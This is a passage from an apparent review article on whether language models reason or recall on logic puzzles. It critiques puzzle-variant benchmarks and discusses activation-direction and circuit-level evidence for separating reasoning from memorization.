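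Gabay and colleagues take the fall in score as a sign that the models had been relying on the familiar pattern. They acknowledge that partial views also make the puzzles harder, but argue that anyone working from first principles would follow the same procedure in both cases. Even if so, the procedure takes many more steps when there is no shortcut. The study has no human scores and no easy puzzles with partial views. Adding a three-person version would help. If a model solved the ten-person puzzles when everyone was visible but failed a three-person puzzle with partial views, it would be hard to argue that it had been reasoning from first principles.

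GPT-5's scores are better evidence that a familiar pattern can mislead a model. With partial views, GPT-5 scored 0.56 in the new settings and only 0.34 in the classic ones. The logic was identical, so extra difficulty can't explain the gap. The classic stories may have prompted the classic solution where it didn't apply. GPT-5 nano did better in the classic settings, so the effect of a familiar story depends on the model.

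The results also leave out five of the nine models, because they did no better than chance on the ordinary muddy-children puzzle. One was Claude Opus 4.6, at 46%. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation. A model without extended reasoning would have had to answer before working through the puzzle, so this score is probably a poor measure of what Claude Opus 4.6 can do when it can reason first.

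Solving a problem by turning it into a familiar one can be reasoning or recall, depending on whether the solver checks that the old method still applies. Webb and colleagues treat this kind of conversion as the normal way that people use analogies, and they describe GPT-4 as doing the same when it turned shuffled letters into numbers. It is also legitimate for a mathematician to notice that a new equation is an old one in disguise. A model that matches the gymnasts to the muddy children, checks that everyone can see everyone else, and applies the formula to the new numbers has reasoned from the text. If it skips the check, it has relied on recall for the one step that mattered. Only puzzles where the old method fails, like the new-method problems that Huang and colleagues wrote, can separate the two.

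*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization more narrowly, as reproducing text almost word for word. It uses *comprehension* for knowledge that a model can still apply when the wording changes, without any problem-specific reasoning. By that definition, a model that recognizes a disguised account of Waterloo and remembers who won is showing comprehension. It is more important to state what a test rules out than to choose between these labels.

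### Evidence from inside the network

All of these tests infer what a model is doing from its answers. With an open model, researchers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave models two sets of questions. One set needed reasoning, such as working out (5 + 2) × 3, and the other needed memory, such as naming the capital of the United States. At each layer $l$ of the network, they subtracted the average activation for the second set from the average for the first:

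$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)}=\operatorname{mean}\,\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(\text{reasoning questions})-\operatorname{mean}\,\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(\text{memory questions}).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$ is the list of activations at the last token of the question. The result is a direction, and an activation that lies further along it looks more like the activations for reasoning questions. Hong and colleagues also removed or changed the part of an activation that lies along this direction to influence how the model answers. In two dimensions, removing the horizontal direction from (3, 4) would leave (0, 4).

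A direction like this could help an evaluator judge whether a model is relying more on recall or reasoning for a particular question, but it may partly reflect the subject of the questions, since sums contain numbers and symbols and questions about capitals contain place names. A stricter test would use one kind of question throughout. If activations looked more like recall when Waterloo was named than when it was disguised, and there was no such difference for obscure battles, the subject couldn't explain the result.

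The direction may also change as a model learns. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia and colleagues (2026) computed a direction before training and used it throughout to judge whether the model's responses were closer to reasoning or to memory. They kept it fixed because, they argued, the training method stops the model from moving far from its starting point. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question, but asks whether the direction found before training is still the right one afterwards. Until that is settled, it's safer to recompute the direction for each version of a model.

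Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on knights and knaves puzzles, then gave it 200 true and 200 false statements about the puzzles. A simple classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using activations from the model's middle layers. But they measured accuracy on the same 400 statements they had used to fit the classifier, and with thousands of activations to choose from, a classifier can fit 400 examples even if there is no real pattern. The better evidence is that the same procedure worked much less well on the model before training.

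They also tried to predict which solved puzzles the model would fail after a small change. On puzzles with three characters, a classifier that used the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for one that used features of the text, such as its words and length. The activations therefore improved prediction only slightly. The labels came from the same altered puzzles as the memorization score, so if the model failed an altered puzzle by chance, the classifier learned to call that puzzle memorized.

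Another approach is to look for the parts of a network that carry out an abstract rule. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines small models, including Qwen3-4B, and finds a three-stage circuit made of *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of a text to another. The circuit first appeared in a task about repeating patterns such as ABA and ABB. A similar circuit appeared in letter-string analogies, with the same leading heads in the second and third stages but different ones in the first. This overlap is hard to explain if a model only stores answers. However, the analogies used the ordinary alphabet, so the models could still have relied on its familiar order. Repeating the analysis with a shuffled alphabet would show whether the circuit also works when the familiar order gives the wrong answer.
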